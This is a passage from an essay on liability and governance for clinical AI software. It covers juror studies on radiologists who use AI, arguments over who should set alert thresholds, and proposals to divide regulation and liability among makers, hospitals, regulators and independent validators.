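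### How jurors judge clinicians who use AI

When software only advises, a clinician can be blamed for ignoring it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. Participants considered a radiologist who missed an abnormality more culpable if AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, thinks this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had used no AI. Telling participants the AI's error rates softened their judgment, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

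This matters for alert thresholds because a low threshold leaves a long record of alerts that radiologists dismissed. In Ankara, only 4% of one product's alerts for air around the lung were correct. A radiologist would be right to dismiss most of them, but a jury would hear about the real one that the radiologist dismissed. The radiologist's lawyer would want the jury to know that 96% of the alerts were false.

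The radiologist's working method also affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once with AI, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it twice, though the error and the injury were the same. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study didn't examine why. Brian Sheppard, a co-author, told Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that hospitals could use such results to weigh the costs and benefits of a workflow. A second reading takes time, and hospitals often buy the software to save time.

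*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared the United States, where lay jurors usually decide whether a doctor was negligent, with Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy that the physician chose after consulting an AI system. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

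| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US laypeople (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German laypeople (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard | No | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

(The paper prints the 6.1 as "60.07", which must be a misprint for 6.07.)

American laypeople and German physicians judged the same nonstandard dose more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. The differences were modest, and every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. The physicians all came from four academic hospitals, and ratings in an online survey may not match court decisions. Still, the results suggest that a doctor who follows the software is usually safer in court than one who rejects it. That weakens the common assumption that doctors will protect patients from a badly chosen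 threshold by overruling it.

None of these experiments involved a scan that nobody had read. If people blame a radiologist more after one reading of a scan than after two, they may also judge a hospital harshly for arranging that nobody read it.

### The case for each chooser

The maker's case for choosing the threshold rests on its data, which are sometimes more limited than buyers assume. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI devices by the end of 2025, and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of them. The maker also benefits from a threshold that produces good performance figures, and buyers often can't check them. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* states that health systems can't compare even basic facts about the dozens of sepsis models on sale.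 One model performed poorly because it relied on orders for intravenous antibiotics, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection.

The hospital and doctor groups in Vaidya's report want developers to be liable for generative AI devices. Developers who take on that liability can fairly ask to control the threshold, since few companies would accept liability for a number that somebody else can change.

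A regulator has no product to sell and can treat every maker alike. But a uniform threshold wouldn't protect patients equally, because scores shift between sites. The regulator would need to see results from each site, and the FDA sees few of them. According to STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026), the agency has called its methods for monitoring products on the market "inadequate". Gary Weissman, who studies the regulation of clinical AI, told STAT News that hospitals' own monitoring is also insufficient.

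A hospital knows how many radiologists it has and how long its patients wait. An expert interviewed by Penn LDI, a health policy institute, calls local validation "nonnegotiable", citing the failure of Epic's sepsis model. But hospitals also have a financial interest, since every cleared X-ray saves them money, and many can't afford local validation. *Michelle M. Mello's Testimony Before the US House Committee* warns that many AI tools won't save hospitals money, and recommends changing how insurers and public programmes pay hospitals so that they can afford to use and monitor tools that work.

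An individual professional can notice what the score leaves out, such as a patient's cough or family history. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* describes the surgeon as owning every decision made during care, and asks whether a surgeon is negligent for following bad AI advice or for ignoring good advice. But if ten radiologists each chose their own threshold, a patient's chance of having a scan read would depend on who was working that day. Professionals are therefore better suited to make exceptions than to set the general threshold.

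Patients suffer from both kinds of error, and may weigh them differently from the people who run screening programmes. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and colleagues surveyed American women for *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (2000). Of those who answered, 63% considered 500 or more false alarms per life saved reasonable, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more.

In Grampian, raising the threshold avoided about 760 call-backs for each cancer that the software no longer flagged. If finding one in ten of those cancers earlier would have saved a life, that is about 7,600 false alarms per life saved. More than a third of the women in the survey would apparently have accepted that many, even though the original threshold would have meant calling back almost half of everyone screened. They didn't have to account for the radiologists' time, and false alarms are easy to accept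 in a questionnaire. Even so, a screening programme shouldn't assume it knows what its patients want. It could ask them, using its own figures and including the longer waits that more call-backs would cause.

### Dividing the decision

Since each party has part of the necessary knowledge, dividing the decision seems sensible. A regulator could set limits, the hospital could choose within them, and an independent party could check the results. The limits should apply to outcomes instead of scores, because a threshold of 7 on one X-ray machine may produce the same outcomes as a threshold of 10 on another.

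For example, the regulator might allow the X-ray software to clear at most 4% of abnormal X-rays. In the hospital's test, it cleared 1% of them at a threshold of 10 and 3% at 15. The hospital could pick either, depending on its backlog and what its patients said they would accept.

Checking compliance is harder because six misses among 200 abnormal X-rays are consistent with a true miss rate of anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The hospital couldn't prove from its own data that a threshold of 15 kept misses within the limit, so it would have to pool results with other hospitals. An independent validator, like those banks use, could check compliance and have the power to order a lower threshold while the evidence was incomplete.

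Liability could follow the same division. The maker would pay if the software performed worse than promised at the chosen threshold, and the hospital would pay if it went outside the limits, skipped the checks or ignored a warning. This would encourage each to do its part, but the patient who scored 9 might get nothing, because everybody had followed the rules. Some EU countries already compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective, and the new Directive leaves room for such schemes. A similar fund for AI would be fair, since the misses harm a few patients while the others benefit from shorter waits.

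Some proposals are modelled on medical licensing. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* quotes an expert who favours structured evaluation, supervised use and regular recertification. A national body could license a model, and each hospital could then decide what to let it do, as it does with a newly hired surgeon. But a model can be used in hundreds of hospitals at once, so a mistake in licensing one could harm many more people than a mistake in licensing a surgeon.

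### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centres

Large teaching hospitals increasingly build their own models, which makes them both the maker and the deploying organisation. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. In RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, three experts said they support the plan.

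Gottlieb has also asked the FDA to exempt more decision-support software from review before sale. Healthcare Dive listed him at the time as a partner in a venture capital firm and a board member of Tempus AI and Illumina. These interests are a reason to examine his arguments carefully, though the arguments may still be right.

Separate rules have a clear attraction for thresholds, because an academic centre has the scores, the patients' records and its own statisticians, and so could find and correct a bad threshold within days, without waiting for a maker. But the people who built the model would also be judging it, and their reputations may depend on its success, so an independent check would be at least as important as for a commercial product.

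UC San Diego, which runs an academic medical centre itself, disagreed in its response to the White House. It wanted one approach to overseeing health AI, whether the developer is a health-record company, an AI company or a researcher. That seems right once a model leaves the centre that built it, because a small hospital that receives the model has neither the builder's patients nor its statisticians. Separate rules are easier to defend for a model that stays where it was built, if the centre reports its threshold and missed cases to someone outside the centre.
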